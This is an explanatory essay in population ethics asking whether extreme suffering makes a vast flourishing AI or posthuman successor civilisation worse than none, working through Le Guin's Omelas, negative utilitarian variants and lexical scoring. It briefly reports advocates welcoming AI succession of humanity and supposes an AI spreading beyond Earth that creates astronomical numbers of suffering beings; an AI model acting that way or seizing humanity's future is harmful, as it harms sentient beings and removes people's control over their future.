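# Does Extreme Suffering Disqualify a Flourishing AI or Posthuman Future? Lexical Thresholds and the Omelas Objection

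## What does it mean to say that suffering disqualifies a flourishing future?

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Some of its hardest questions concern the distant future. Humanity might one day give way to a successor civilisation of posthumans (descendants of ours who have changed too much to count as human) or sentient machines (machines that can feel). Such a civilisation could be enormous, and nearly all its members could live better than anyone lives now, while a few suffered about as badly as a being can suffer. Philosophers disagree about whether this future would be good overall, largely because they disagree about whether one person's happiness can ever make up for another person's agony.

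### The hope for a successor

The Swedish utilitarian philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö put the hopeful case in the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* in 2016, and Knutsson (2019) translates the central passage in *The world destruction argument*. Tännsjö writes that it is good for each generation to die and make way for people who see the world with fresh eyes. He then asks why we would not also make way for beings who were wiser, more peaceable, more inventive and better at surviving whatever might otherwise end us. He guesses that the change begins with genetically improved people and continues with artificial intelligences, until happy beings multiply across the universe. He asks the reader to imagine a starry sky in which "each light that twinkles towards you is a blissful robot". As far as Knutsson knows, Tännsjö has never written in favour of killing anyone to bring this about, and he may have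 a slow and peaceful replacement in mind.

Some people who work on AI now welcome successors in similar terms. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards), told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable. He argued that no government or organisation can settle for all of humanity how the world should go, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent things gain resources and power. Sutton encouraged people to "think positively" about this and said that "we should be proud" of bringing it about. Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur, holds symposiums on what he calls a worthy successor. The Center for Genetics and Society excerpts a June 2025 WIRED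 report in which he describes the moral aim of advanced AI as an intelligence that "you would gladly prefer" over humanity to determine the future path of life.

It is hard to say how many people think this way. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, says they are few but hold very influential positions. Journalists call some of them "AI successionists", meaning people who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir. Torres (2026), a critic of all such views, argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that the label leaves out a larger group. These people also want posthumans to take over from our species, but want them to be transformed versions of us, created for instance by merging with machines or uploading human minds. The distinction matters little for the question of suffering, since an uploaded human could suffer as much as a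 robot could.

Even if Sutton's four steps all hold, they show only that successors will come, and he grants that the results could be good or bad. Patel pressed him on this point, noting that the Nazis were humans and that if we expected the next generation to be Nazis, we would worry about handing them power, however close the kinship. The size of a civilisation and the intelligence of its members do not settle how well they fare either. Tännsjö stipulates that his sky has no unhappy lights in it. Knutsson offers a darker picture. He cites the historian Edward Peters, who judged that the torture methods of the late twentieth century could cause much more intense pain than earlier ones, and he finds it easy to imagine that future methods will be worse still. He also discusses the writer Brian Tomasik's worry that an artificial intelligence spreading beyond Earth in search of resources might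 create astronomical numbers of suffering beings. Neither picture is a forecast, but a civilisation large enough to fill Tännsjö's sky could include a great many unhappy lives, and the philosophical problem begins with those lives.

### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who says that extreme suffering disqualifies a flourishing future might mean that the future is worse than one with no people at all, only that it is worse than some other future we could have, or that it would be wrong to bring it about. A person can consistently accept any one of these claims and reject the other two, unless they make further assumptions about morality.

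Comparing a future of successors with an empty one means holding history fixed up to their arrival, then adding either them or nobody. How history came to stop is not part of the comparison. Whether anyone should make it stop is a separate question, which a threshold view also has to face. Philosophers have asked similar questions about the existing world. Crisp (2021), in *Would extinction be so bad?*, calls the value of the planet's continued existence an open question, given the amount of suffering on it. Even Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, start by granting that a future with humanity may be better or worse than one without it. In a separate essay, Knutsson collects bleaker remarks, including David Benatar's claim that it would be better if humanity died out because no new people came to exist. The idea that a populated future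 could be worse than an empty one is a minority position with a real following, and people can reach it without considering AI.

Saying that a future is worse than some available alternative is a much weaker claim than saying that suffering disqualifies it. Almost any future is worse than a slightly improved version of itself. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in Forethought's *Better Futures* series on how to make the long-term future go well, has a section headed "Eutopia is fragile". But a civilisation could fall well short of the best and still be very good. The comparison depends on which alternatives are really available. If designers could build the same successor without the victims, the version with victims is worse, as nearly every moral theory agrees. The hard cases are those where the rest of the future can't exist without the victims, or where the future without them would also be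 much smaller.

A theory of which outcomes are better or worse, which philosophers call an axiology, does not by itself settle which acts are wrong. Mogensen (2022) says in *The weight of suffering* that the view he examines is only a fragment of an axiology and so does not tell anyone what they ought to do. Southan, in a plain-language summary of the paper, mentions two considerations that could favour humanity's survival even if survival made the outcome worse: its continuation gives meaning to human lives, and humanity may have a value of its own that we ought to preserve. Conversely, many people think it wrong to torment one innocent person for the benefit of others even when the total result is better. This is one way to read Ursula K. Le Guin's story about Omelas, a joyful city whose happiness depends on the misery of a single child.

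Under traditional total act-utilitarianism, as Knutsson defines it, an act is right if and only if nothing else the agent could have done would lead to a greater total of well-being. Bringing about a future is then wrong exactly when an available alternative would have been better, that is, would have contained more total well-being. Most other moral theories distinguish whether bringing about a future is wrong from whether that future is worse than an alternative. Sutton's claim that successors are inevitable also affects these two questions differently. If successors will come whatever anyone does, it is hard to see how anyone could do wrong by failing to prevent them, but we can still ask whether their coming is better than nothing.

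### Adding up lives

To rank futures, one needs some idea of how good each life in them is for the person who lives it. Philosophers usually assume a scale of lifetime well-being with a zero point. Mogensen puts zero at the level above which a life is worth living and below which it is not. A flourishing life lies far above zero, and a life of torture lies far below it.

Total utilitarianism is the simplest axiology to build on such a scale. It holds that one outcome is better than another if the sum of everyone's well-being, happiness minus suffering, is greater. If a future holds *n* lives at level *a* and *m* lives at level *b*, its value is *na* + *mb*. Only this total matters, so it makes no difference who has the happiness, or whether the suffering falls on a few people or is spread thinly over many.

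That formula involves two operations, which people can accept or reject separately. Aggregation is adding up the goods and harms of different people to compare outcomes. Offsetting is making up for suffering with happiness, so that the two together are better than neither. Someone might aggregate harms, holding that a thousand tortured lives are a thousand times as bad as one, and still deny that any amount of happiness could offset even one. Offsetting within a single life is more familiar than offsetting between lives. A patient who chooses a painful operation for ten healthy years afterwards gets those years, but when one being is in agony and another is blissful, the one in agony gets nothing. Much of the resistance to total utilitarianism comes from this lack of compensation for the one who suffers.

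Views that reject offsetting need a third idea, lexical priority. One thing has lexical priority over another when any amount of the first counts for more than every amount of the second. The term comes from dictionary order, where every word beginning with *a* comes before every word beginning with *b*, whatever letters follow. Olympic medal tables often work the same way, ranking a country with one gold medal above a country with none, however many silvers the second country has. A lexical threshold view gives this priority to suffering beyond some severity, so no amount of happiness can offset it. Happiness can still offset milder suffering, such as a toothache or a disappointing year.

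### Four imagined futures

Four imagined futures make the disagreement concrete. In Empty, no one comes after us. In Clean, the successor civilisation contains a trillion flourishing lives (10<sup>12</sup>, more than a hundred times the number of people alive today) and no terrible ones. One Victim is Clean plus one tortured life, with suffering beyond whatever threshold a threshold view sets. Vast contains 10<sup>28</sup> flourishing lives and 10<sup>13</sup> tortured ones.

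Mogensen supports the large number in Vast with an estimate by Toby Newberry that, even on conservative assumptions, the expected number of future people is 10<sup>28</sup>, or ten billion billion billion. Only one person in 10<sup>15</sup> in Vast is tortured, a far lower rate than in any human society so far. Yet the victims number ten trillion, over a thousand times as many people as are alive today.

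For the sums, let a flourishing life count for +100 and a tortured life for −10,000. Total utilitarianism then gives the following values.

| Future | Flourishing lives | Tortured lives | Total well-being |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean | 10<sup>12</sup> | 0 | 10<sup>14</sup> |
| One Victim | 10<sup>12</sup> | 1 | 10<sup>14</sup> − 10<sup>4</sup>, about 10<sup>14</sup> |
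| Vast | 10<sup>28</sup> | 10<sup>13</sup> | 10<sup>30</sup> − 10<sup>17</sup>, about 10<sup>30</sup> |

The single victim lowers the total in One Victim by 10,000 units out of a hundred trillion, the same loss as if a hundred of the trillion flourishing lives had never begun. In Vast, the ten trillion victims lower the total by one part in 10<sup>13</sup>. So a total utilitarian ranks Vast first by an enormous margin, even though Clean has no victims. Clean comes second, followed closely by One Victim, and Empty is far behind in last place.

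The weights are illustrative, and people dispute all of them. They make a tortured life a hundred times as bad as a flourishing life is good, and no one has a method for measuring that ratio. Experts can disagree even about creatures they can observe. Knutsson reports that, on a scale from −10 to 10, the agricultural economist F. Bailey Norwood scored the lives of American chickens raised for meat at 3, while the animal welfare expert Sara Shields scored them at −8, so they disagreed about whether these lives are worth living. Knutsson himself denies that positive well-being exists. On his view the +100 should be zero at most, so Clean is no better than Empty and Vast has a total of −10<sup>17</sup> or lower.

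A total utilitarian can also keep the value of a flourishing life at +100 and assign a tortured life a larger negative value. One Victim falls below Empty once a tortured life is worse than −10<sup>14</sup>. Vast has a thousand times as many flourishing lives for each victim, so it falls below Empty only once a tortured life is worse than −10<sup>17</sup>. If a tortured life is worth −10<sup>15</sup>, One Victim is worse than Empty, but Vast is still better than Empty despite its ten trillion victims. A lexical threshold view ranks both One Victim and Vast below Empty.

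## What does the Omelas story show?

Le Guin's 1973 short story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas* is the best-known picture of a flourishing society with one victim. Some philosophers use it, or older cases like it, to argue that no amount of happiness can make up for certain kinds of suffering. Others think the story horrifies us for a different reason.

### The terms of the bargain

The story opens on the morning of the summer festival in Omelas, a city by the sea. The city has no king, soldiers, slaves or secret police, and its people are intelligent, passionate adults. The narrator invites readers to add whatever they like, such as trains, a cure for the common cold or an orgy. The narrator then asks whether readers believe in the city and, expecting that they don't, describes a child locked in a basement room.

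In Omelas, a child sits in a locked, windowless room in a cellar. It is nearly ten but looks about six. It lives on half a bowl of corn meal and grease a day, is covered in sores, and sits in its own excrement. It remembers sunlight and its mother's voice, and it sometimes promises the people at the door that it will be good. Everyone in the city knows about the child and knows that their happiness, including their children's health and the abundant harvest, depends wholly on its misery. No one may say even a kind word to it, and if anyone brought it out and comforted it, the city's prosperity would end that same day.

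The people of Omelas usually learn this between the ages of eight and twelve. Many of the young go to see the child and come home in tears or in a rage. Over the years most of them accept the arrangement, partly by telling themselves that the child is now too damaged to enjoy its freedom. A few leave Omelas instead, each walking alone towards a place that the narrator cannot describe and that may not exist.

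The idea is older than Le Guin's story. In Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880), Ivan Karamazov asks his brother whether he would build an edifice of human destiny in which everyone would at last be happy if he had to torture one small girl to death, or at least build on her "unavenged tears". The philosopher and psychologist William James made the same point in one sentence of a lecture, *The Moral Philosopher and the Moral Life* (1891). He imagines a world better than any utopia, where millions are kept permanently happy on condition that "a certain lost soul on the far-off edge of things" leads a life of lonely torture. Case notes in *Ursula Le Guin’s “The Ones who Walk Away from Omelas”* that Le Guin credited James with the inspiration.

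James had a narrower purpose than most people who cite him. He wanted to show that not all our moral feelings come from associating things with pleasure and pain. He says that even if we felt an impulse to "clutch at the happiness so offered", we would immediately feel how hideous it would be to enjoy it after deliberately accepting the bargain. He does not say in this passage whether the happy millions and the lost soul, taken together, are worse than nobody existing at all.

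### Two explanations of the refusal

The political theorist Jamie Mayerfeld draws the stronger conclusion. Mogensen reports that Mayerfeld, writing about James's case in 1996 and 1998, suggests that such examples support the idea that some suffering is too deep for any happiness to offset. Mayerfeld also considers whether we recoil because the happy people use the victim as a means to their own ends, but he says his intuition survives when he removes that feature. This carries some weight because Mayerfeld is not a utilitarian and denies that happiness and suffering are all that matter in morality. He could have explained the intuition by a rule against using people, but he did not think that was the whole explanation. In *The Moral Asymmetry of Happiness and Suffering* (1996), he argues more generally against treating happiness and suffering as mirror images of each other.

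Mogensen thinks we sympathise with the people who leave because we judge that the citizens wrong the child, whatever we think of the outcome. He points out that leaving is hard to explain as an attempt to improve the world, since the child goes on suffering. It makes more sense as a refusal to be complicit. Philosophers call such reasons agent-relative because they concern each person's own part in a wrong rather than the total amount of harm.

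Mogensen then changes the case so that the child lives in a far-off country and her misery contributes nothing to the happiness of Omelas, but the people of Omelas could not rescue her without destroying that happiness. In this case, he no longer feels that the city's beauty and delight are too little to justify letting her suffering go on.

Others have separated the decision to stay or leave from the moral theory it is supposed to reflect. Firenze's *‘[T]hey, Like the Child, Are Not Free’* defends the character of those who remain in Omelas without appealing to utilitarianism. Bassford's *Conscientious Utilitarianism; or, the Utilitarians Who Walk Away from Omelas* defends classical utilitarianism against the story by appealing to conscience. If a person can stay without being a utilitarian, and a utilitarian can leave, then the decision to leave is weak evidence about how to rank outcomes.

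### Changing one feature at a time

Le Guin's story combines several features that might each lead readers to reject Omelas, and we can find out which ones matter by varying them separately.

The first is that the city's happiness depends on the child's misery. If it didn't, and the citizens could free the child without losing anything, everyone would agree that they should. A version without this dependence therefore needs another reason why the city can't both free the child and stay happy. In Mogensen's version, the reason is that the rescue itself would take so much from the city that it would be ruined. His version and Le Guin's then offer the same two outcomes: a happy city and a wretched child, or a ruined city and a child who is spared. Someone who rejects Omelas because of how those outcomes compare should reject it just as firmly in both versions. If the reaction is weaker in Mogensen's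 version, that is evidence that it was never about the outcomes.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because Mogensen asks whether the people of the city may allow the suffering to continue. Most of us think there are limits to what we must give up for a stranger. Someone could hold that the citizens are entitled to keep their city and still find it regrettable, from an impartial point of view, that the city exists along with the child's suffering. Mogensen's reaction may have faded because rescuing the child would require such a large sacrifice. If so, it is not evidence about whether the city's happiness makes up for the child's pain.

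In a third scenario, between Le Guin's and Mogensen's, the thing that makes people happy also harms someone as a side effect. Case gives the example of distributing an effective vaccine when we can predict that a few people will react badly to it. Most people accept this, so they accept some harm to innocent people for the sake of others. But the people who react badly had the same prospect of benefit as everyone else, and a bad reaction is rarely comparable to years of torment in a cellar. Someone who believes in a threshold can therefore consistently approve of the vaccine and reject Omelas.

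Intention is harder to isolate, because Le Guin's citizens are actively cruel. Someone locks the door, a visitor sometimes kicks the child to make it stand, and under the city's terms nobody may be kind to it. Suppose the child had a disease that caused the same pain, and the only cure would use up everything the city has. Nobody would be inflicting the pain, but the child would suffer just as much, so on a threshold view the situation would be as bad as before. If Mogensen's explanation is right, we would expect to feel pity for the child but no disgust at the citizens, and that does seem a natural response. Mayerfeld can reply that our pity includes the judgement that the festival does nothing to make up for the child's suffering. Each man is reporting his own reaction, and neither has shown that the other's is confused.

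Suppose the bargain still holds but everyone in Omelas has forgotten it, and a machine feeds the child. No one is complicit, and no one has a reason to walk away. A reader who still finds the arrangement terrible can't be objecting to anyone's guilty enjoyment. But a total utilitarian also finds it terrible, because the child's life is a great evil that lowers the total. To support a threshold, a reader has to judge that the city and the child together are worse than no city and no child, and horror at the arrangement doesn't settle that.

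Mogensen moved the child abroad and also stopped others' happiness from depending on the child's suffering, so his example can't show which change weakens our reaction. James put his victim on the far-off edge of things and still found the bargain hideous, which suggests that the dependence matters more than the distance. If distance were the cause, the weaker reaction would deserve less trust, since pain in a far-off country hurts as much as pain in the cellar.

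The last feature is whether the victim would have existed anyway. Le Guin's child had a mother and a life in the sunlight, and we are angry partly because the bargain took these away. The tortured being in One Victim comes into existence along with the civilisation, so it can complain that its life is terrible, but not that it would otherwise have had a better one.

This difference also works against Mogensen in one respect. He is right that leaving Omelas does the child no good, but if people decline to found a civilisation, its victim never exists or suffers. Their choice is closer to Ivan Karamazov's question than to Le Guin's, since Ivan asks whether his brother would build the edifice in the first place, and refusing could save the girl. But Ivan also stipulates that the builder must do the torturing, and a person could refuse for that reason alone.

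No version of the story compares Omelas with an empty world, which is the comparison that matters most for a threshold. Case observes that we don't know what breaking the bargain would bring, because we don't know what Omelas was like before. Le Guin says that the city's prosperity, beauty and delight would be destroyed, but not that its people would vanish. If the harvests and the children's health depend on the bargain, ending it might mean hunger and disease for thousands, some of whom might suffer as badly as the child. Someone who cared above all about reducing extreme suffering could then have a reason to keep the child locked up. So a reader who wants to free the child whatever the consequences is more likely to be following a rule against tormenting innocent people than a threshold view.

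### A spacefaring Omelas

Tomasik (2013), in *Omelas and Space Colonization*, applies the story to the long-term future. He addresses people who think Omelas should not exist but hope that posthumans will fill the universe. More computing power means more ability to create suffering on an astronomical scale, he argues, and although we should try to reduce this risk, we can never make it small enough. He therefore sees space colonisation as a kind of Omelas, but a worse one, because he expects a far higher ratio of suffering to happiness among our successors than in Le Guin's city and sees a nontrivial chance that suffering will exceed happiness. He thinks even people who would happily live in Omelas should hesitate to support colonisation.

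The table shows how many features change on the way from Le Guin's city to Tomasik's future.

| Case | Does the happiness depend on the misery? | Who causes the misery? | Where is the victim? | Would the victim exist anyway? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Le Guin's city | Yes, wholly | Citizens who enforce the terms | In a cellar in the city | Yes |
| James's lost soul | Yes | James does not say | On the far-off edge of things | James does not say |
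| Mogensen's far-off child | No, but a rescue would destroy it | Mogensen does not say | In another country | Yes |
| Tomasik's spacefaring future | No, the misery is a by-product | Natural and social forces that the founders set going | Far away in space and time | Mostly no |

Tomasik anticipates the objection that a posthuman civilisation could in theory abolish all suffering within its reach, and that any suffering remaining in space would be unintended. He replies that the citizens of Omelas don't want the child to suffer either, but they cannot have their paradise without its misery, just as we cannot have ours without the risk of massive suffering.

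The reply is right that regret makes no difference, but it leaves out a difference in how the two groups relate to the suffering. If the child's pain stopped one night, Omelas would collapse, so citizens who want to keep their city need the child to go on suffering, however sorry they are, and must make sure that nobody is kind to it. The founders of a spacefaring civilisation would lose nothing if the suffering in it stopped, and they would be delighted. Many moral philosophers think this difference matters a great deal. According to the traditional doctrine of double effect, it can be permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. Someone who rejects Omelas on that ground can accept the similarities Tomasik points out and still support space colonisation.

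Calling the suffering an accident doesn't excuse much, however. With enough minds in existence, the founders could be almost certain that some would suffer extremely, even though they couldn't say which. A drug company that knows its product will kill one patient in a million can't plead surprise when someone dies. It has to show that it took every reasonable precaution and that the benefits justify the deaths. The founders would have to show the same, and whether any benefit could justify such suffering is exactly what Mayerfeld and Mogensen disagree about. (If extreme suffering is only a small risk, a threshold view faces a further difficulty over how to weigh it.)

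Tomasik's essay also doesn't give his factual premises the support they need. He is surely right that greater computing power brings a greater capacity for creating suffering, but it also brings a greater capacity for preventing it. His claim about the ratio is a judgement, and he gives no estimate to support it. Le Guin speaks of the happiness of thousands, so the rate of extreme suffering in Omelas is one person in several thousand. The rate in Vast was many billions of times lower. Tomasik may still be right that a real future would be worse than Omelas, but showing this would take an argument about how our successors are likely to live, which the size of their civilisation doesn't provide.

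Later in the essay, Tomasik makes a comparison with process theology that fits his case better than Omelas does. Process theology imagines a God of limited power who urges the universe towards better states without controlling it. The theologian David Ray Griffin holds that this God is responsible for evil in the sense that God urged creation towards states in which beings could feel discord intensely. Tomasik says that humanity has a similar relation to the far future. Like the founders, the God of this theology wants no one to suffer but starts something in which some will. The philosopher John Hick doubted that the good could justify this to those who suffered for it, and wrote that the starving and the victims of Auschwitz "can hardly be expected to share" such a God's point of view. Hick's complaint doesn't require that anyone used the victims as a means, so it fits with Mayerfeld's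 reading.

Tomasik says that the implications hold regardless of why someone finds Omelas repugnant, but the reason greatly affects which futures they would reject. He lists readers who object only that the burden is unfair, and who would accept it if everyone suffered a little for their own greater joy. These readers, like Tomasik, would object to a future that concentrates agony in a few beings. Readers who object to the use of a child would reject a successor civilisation that, like Omelas, kept suffering minds at work because it needed what they produced. But they could welcome one in which a few members suffered from illnesses that it was trying hard to cure.

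His most vivid example has the same problem. In 2011 South Korea buried 1.4 million pigs alive. Tomasik asks whether we would bury them ourselves to create new happy individuals, and says this has the same outcome as spending our resources on creating happy individuals instead of preventing such burials. Mogensen could agree about the outcomes but draw the opposite conclusion, that if only the burying revolts us, we are reacting to the act rather than the outcome. Tomasik would answer that we shouldn't let natural and social forces do on our behalf what we would refuse to do ourselves. Yet every parent starts a life that disease or other people may make terrible, and most of us don't think parents cause that suffering. Tomasik might accept what his principle implies about parents, since he regards nonexistence as completely fine for everyone.

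His own changes of mind show that a first reaction to the story settles little. When he read it in 2006, he decided that caring so much about one child meant failing to appreciate how much joy there was in the rest of the city. By 2013 he thought happiness had no intrinsic value, and by 2022 he thought it had a tiny amount, which could never outweigh extreme suffering.

He also concedes that there is no acceptable way to stop the technology, since only a collapse of society or a ban by a world government would do it. A person who turns against the project may therefore be like the people who leave Omelas, who avoid complicity but change nothing for the victims.

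### The present world as a comparison

Magnus Vinding, who writes on ethical views that prioritize reducing suffering, compares Le Guin's city with our world in *Far From Omelas* (2022). He points to the millions of children who die every year from preventable causes, the billions of land animals on factory farms, and the far greater number of wild animals that starve or are killed by predators and parasites. The child's suffering in Omelas at least secures everyone else's happiness, whereas most suffering in our world achieves nothing. Vinding concludes that someone who would leave Omelas cannot defend spreading conditions like ours beyond Earth.

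In *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) he calls our world much worse than Omelas "on every measure". He cites survey data from the 2017 World Happiness Report, in which about 200 million people rated their lives in the lowest category. That is roughly one person in forty, compared with one in several thousand in Omelas. Giving the lowest rating on a questionnaire is very different from living a life of torture, and many of those people may have lives worth living. But the difference in proportions is so large that the comparison would probably hold even if only a small fraction of them were as badly off as the child.

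Omelas is worse than our world in one respect, because its citizens knowingly impose the misery to secure their own happiness. Most misery in our world isn't needed for anyone's happiness, and we could cure a child's malaria without taking away anyone else's. As Vinding says, that makes our suffering more pointless. It also gives us a stronger reason to relieve the suffering, but it doesn't show that the good lives around it fail to make up for it. Factory farming is the closest real parallel to Le Guin's story, because people keep animals in misery for their own benefit and prefer not to look. Our excuse is weaker than that of Omelas's citizens, since we could give up factory-farmed products and keep nearly everything else.

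Vinding's comparison also raises a problem for readers who side with those who walk away. If one wretched child makes Omelas worse than nothing, then the present world, with its millions of wretched children, is far worse than nothing. Few of these readers believe that. Those who don't can either change their minds about the present world, as Vinding would encourage them to, or conclude that their refusal to stay was not a judgement about whether the city's happiness made up for the child's misery.

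Vinding argues that our confidence in the present world is a poor guide. He cites a pilot study by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who had students' phones buzz at random moments and asked whether they would relive the experience they had just had. On average they said no 72 per cent of the time. Metzinger says the data don't count as significant, and someone can be glad to be alive without wanting to repeat a dull bus ride. The study gives some reason to doubt that most lives are as good as people say, but it doesn't show whether good lives can make up for bad ones.

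A successor civilisation with one tortured member in several thousand would have a much smaller share of victims than the present does in Vinding's picture. It could still have far more victims in total, since the ten trillion in Vast are fifty thousand times as many as the 200 million in his survey figure. If our successors replaced us and numbered only thousands, with a single victim among them, then even someone who believes that nothing can make up for that victim's suffering should prefer that future to the world as it is.

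## What exactly does a lexical threshold view claim?

The belief that some suffering can never be made up for is a form of negative utilitarianism, a family of views that give suffering more weight than happiness. The family traces back to Karl Popper, who wrote that pleasure cannot outweigh pain, especially when they belong to different people. R. N. Smart named the idea but thought its consequences were unacceptable. Popper replied that he had only meant it as a rule of thumb for public policy, but others have since defended it as a theory of what makes outcomes better or worse.

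### Four strengths of negative utilitarianism

Toby Ord (2013), in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, sorts negative utilitarian views into four types according to how heavily they weight suffering. On the absolute view, only suffering counts. Ord imagines a joyful utopia, free of suffering, that is about to lose nearly all its happiness, leaving its people with only the pleasures of muzak and potatoes. An absolute negative utilitarian doesn't mind whether this happens, because nobody will suffer either way.

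On the lexical view, happiness counts too, but no amount of it can outweigh even the slightest suffering. A lexical negative utilitarian would protect the utopia from a pointless loss of happiness, but would let its inhabitants' lives become barely worth living if this spared one of them a prick from a rose thorn. On the lexical threshold view, happiness can outweigh the thorn prick, but no amount of happiness can outweigh suffering beyond some threshold. On the weak view, enough happiness can outweigh any suffering, but suffering counts for more, according to an exchange rate or a more complicated function.

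The table shows how each type ranks three of the imagined futures from best to worst. The futures are Empty, Clean (a trillion flourishing lives) and One Victim (Clean plus one tortured life). The ranking can depend on whether flourishing lives contain any suffering.

| View | If flourishing lives contain no suffering | If they contain ordinary aches and setbacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute | Clean and Empty tie, then One Victim | Empty, Clean, One Victim |
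| Lexical | Clean, Empty, One Victim | Empty, Clean, One Victim |
| Lexical threshold | Clean, Empty, One Victim | Clean, Empty, One Victim |
| Weak | Clean, One Victim, Empty, unless the exchange rate is enormous | Clean above One Victim, with Empty's place depending on the rate |

Only on the threshold view is Clean better than Empty, and One Victim worse, whether or not good lives include the odd toothache. (This assumes that the threshold applies to how badly a single being fares, so that a trillion toothaches don't add up to something beyond it.)

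A weak negative utilitarian, who counts a unit of suffering *k* times as much as a unit of happiness, will find that ranking hard to reproduce. If flourishing lives contain no suffering, One Victim is worth 10<sup>14</sup> − 10<sup>4</sup>*k*, so it stays better than Empty until *k* reaches ten billion. If, more realistically, each flourishing life contains 110 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, any *k* above 11 makes each of those lives a net loss, and Clean falls below Empty. A fixed exchange rate high enough to rank One Victim below Empty will therefore almost always rank Clean below Empty too. A rate that rises with the severity of the suffering might do better.

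Ord rejects all four types and says that, to the best of his knowledge, no mainstream philosopher has ever supported negative utilitarianism. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* disputes this, citing philosophers such as Thomas Metzinger, Clark Wolf and J. W. N. Watkins, who called himself "sort of negative utilitarian". These philosophers don't all hold the same view, and the list doesn't show that any of them believes in a threshold. Ord's own example of someone who believes in a threshold is the writer David Pearce, who holds that no amount of happiness can justify Auschwitz.

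### Adding one tortured life

"Some amount of suffering" is vague, and Mogensen gives a more exact definition. He writes [*L*] for a population of one person whose whole life has the welfare level *L*, and *m*[*L*] for *m* such people. *X* + *Y* is the population made up of everyone in *X* and everyone in *Y*, and *X* ≻ *Y* means that *X* is morally better than *Y*. The view is then that there is some extremely negative level, *L*<sub>tortured</sub>, such that for every population *X*, and every population *Y* made up only of lives worth living,

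*X* ≻ *X* + *Y* + [*L*<sub>tortured</sub>].

In words, there is a kind of life so bad that adding even one makes any population worse, however many happy lives come with it and however happy they are. This level of badness has to be the same for every *X* and *Y*. A total utilitarian can agree that, for any particular happy population, some possible life is bad enough to cancel all its happiness, but denies that a single level of badness could do this for every happy population.

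If *X* is Empty and *Y* is a trillion flourishing lives, the formula puts One Victim below Empty. Vast has 10<sup>28</sup> flourishing lives and 10<sup>13</sup> tortured ones. We can build it from Empty in ten trillion steps, each adding 10<sup>15</sup> flourishing lives and one tortured life. Each step makes the world worse, so Vast is worse than Empty.

The formula only ranks outcomes, whereas all four of Ord's types also include the claim that the right act is the one with the best outcome.

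An absolute or lexical negative utilitarian could also accept the formula, since they think that no happiness makes up for any suffering. A threshold view adds that happiness can make up for milder suffering. With one further assumption, the two claims imply that a tortured life is worse than any number of barely bad lives, which fall just short of being worth living. Suppose that ten happy lives can make up for one barely bad life. Then a world with ten million happy lives and a million barely bad ones is at least as good as an empty world. A world with the same ten million happy lives and one tortured life is worse than an empty world, and so worse than the first world. If people who exist either way make no difference to the comparison, a principle called separability, we can leave out the happy people, who are the same in both worlds. One tortured life is therefore worse than a million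 barely bad ones, and the same argument works for any larger number.

So someone who holds the threshold view and accepts separability must give extreme suffering priority over any amount of mild suffering, as well as over any amount of happiness. In an essay on types of negative utilitarianism, Tomasik (2013) includes both priorities in his definition. His example is that a minute in a brazen bull, a hollow bronze statue in which victims were said to be roasted alive, might be worse than any number of stubbed toes.

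Mogensen also defines a weaker version, in which it takes some number *m* of tortured lives to make any population worse:

*X* ≻ *X* + *Y* + *m*[*L*<sub>tortured</sub>].

He suggests ten billion might be a reasonable value for *m*. One Victim has far fewer victims, so the formula alone doesn't place it below Empty. But Vast has ten trillion victims, a thousand times as many as needed. The formula therefore places it below Empty, even though only one in 10<sup>15</sup> of its members is tortured.

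### A scoring system without offsetting

A view can add up well-being without allowing offsetting, because the totals need not be single numbers. With single numbers, a small positive amount added to itself often enough exceeds any larger amount. We can instead give each world a score (*S*, *H*), where *S* is the number of tortured lives and *H* is the total well-being of everyone else. When we combine two groups of people, we add their *S* scores together and their *H* scores together. The world with the lower *S* is better, and if two worlds tie on *S*, the one with the higher *H* is better.

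With a flourishing life worth +100, as before, the four futures come out as follows.

| Future | Score (*S*, *H*) | Rank by pairs | Rank by total well-being |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | (0, 10<sup>14</sup>) | 1 | 2 |
| Empty | (0, 0) | 2 | 4 |
| One Victim | (1, 10<sup>14</sup>) | 3 | 3 |
| Vast | (10<sup>13</sup>, 10<sup>30</sup>) | 4 | 1 |

Happiness still matters in this system. If the flourishing population of One Victim doubles while the number of victims stays the same, the score improves from (1, 10<sup>14</sup>) to (1, 2 × 10<sup>14</sup>). But if a second tortured life comes with the extra people, the score is (2, 2 × 10<sup>14</sup>), which is worse than the original. A barely bad life worth −1 has the score (0, −1), so a single flourishing life more than makes up for it.

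The system is consistent. It ranks any two worlds, and its rankings are never circular. Everyone counts equally, and adding the same people to two worlds never changes which is better. The logic of adding up well-being therefore doesn't require offsetting. But a consistent system can still be false, so we need other reasons to believe that some suffering works like *S*.

Jacob Nebel, in *Totalism Without Repugnance*, uses similar pairs to avoid the conclusion that a vast number of drab lives could be better than billions of excellent ones. He scores each life on an important dimension and a trivial one. He argues that adding such pairs is still a way of adding up well-being, and that ranking outcomes by these sums still treats more well-being as better. He also uses the pairs to deny that enough barely bad lives would be worse than billions of horrible ones. But excellent lives score above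 zero on his important dimension, so they can make up for horrible ones. If a flourishing life scores +1 on that dimension and a tortured life −100, One Victim has a large positive total there and beats Empty. Comparing one column first therefore rules out offsetting only if nothing good goes into that column, as in the (*S*, *H*) system.

Mathematicians call a scale Archimedean if enough of any smaller quantity always exceeds a larger one. The real numbers have this property, since for any positive *x* and *y*, some whole number *n* makes *nx* greater than *y*. So if a total utilitarian scores a flourishing life at 100 and a tortured life at −10,000, 101 flourishing lives outweigh one tortured life. If the tortured life scores −10<sup>15</sup>, it takes a little over ten trillion, but some number is always enough. A lexical view can instead score outcomes as pairs and compare the number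 of tortured lives first. Then *n* flourishing lives and one tortured life score (1, 100*n*), which is worse than (0, 0) for every *n*.

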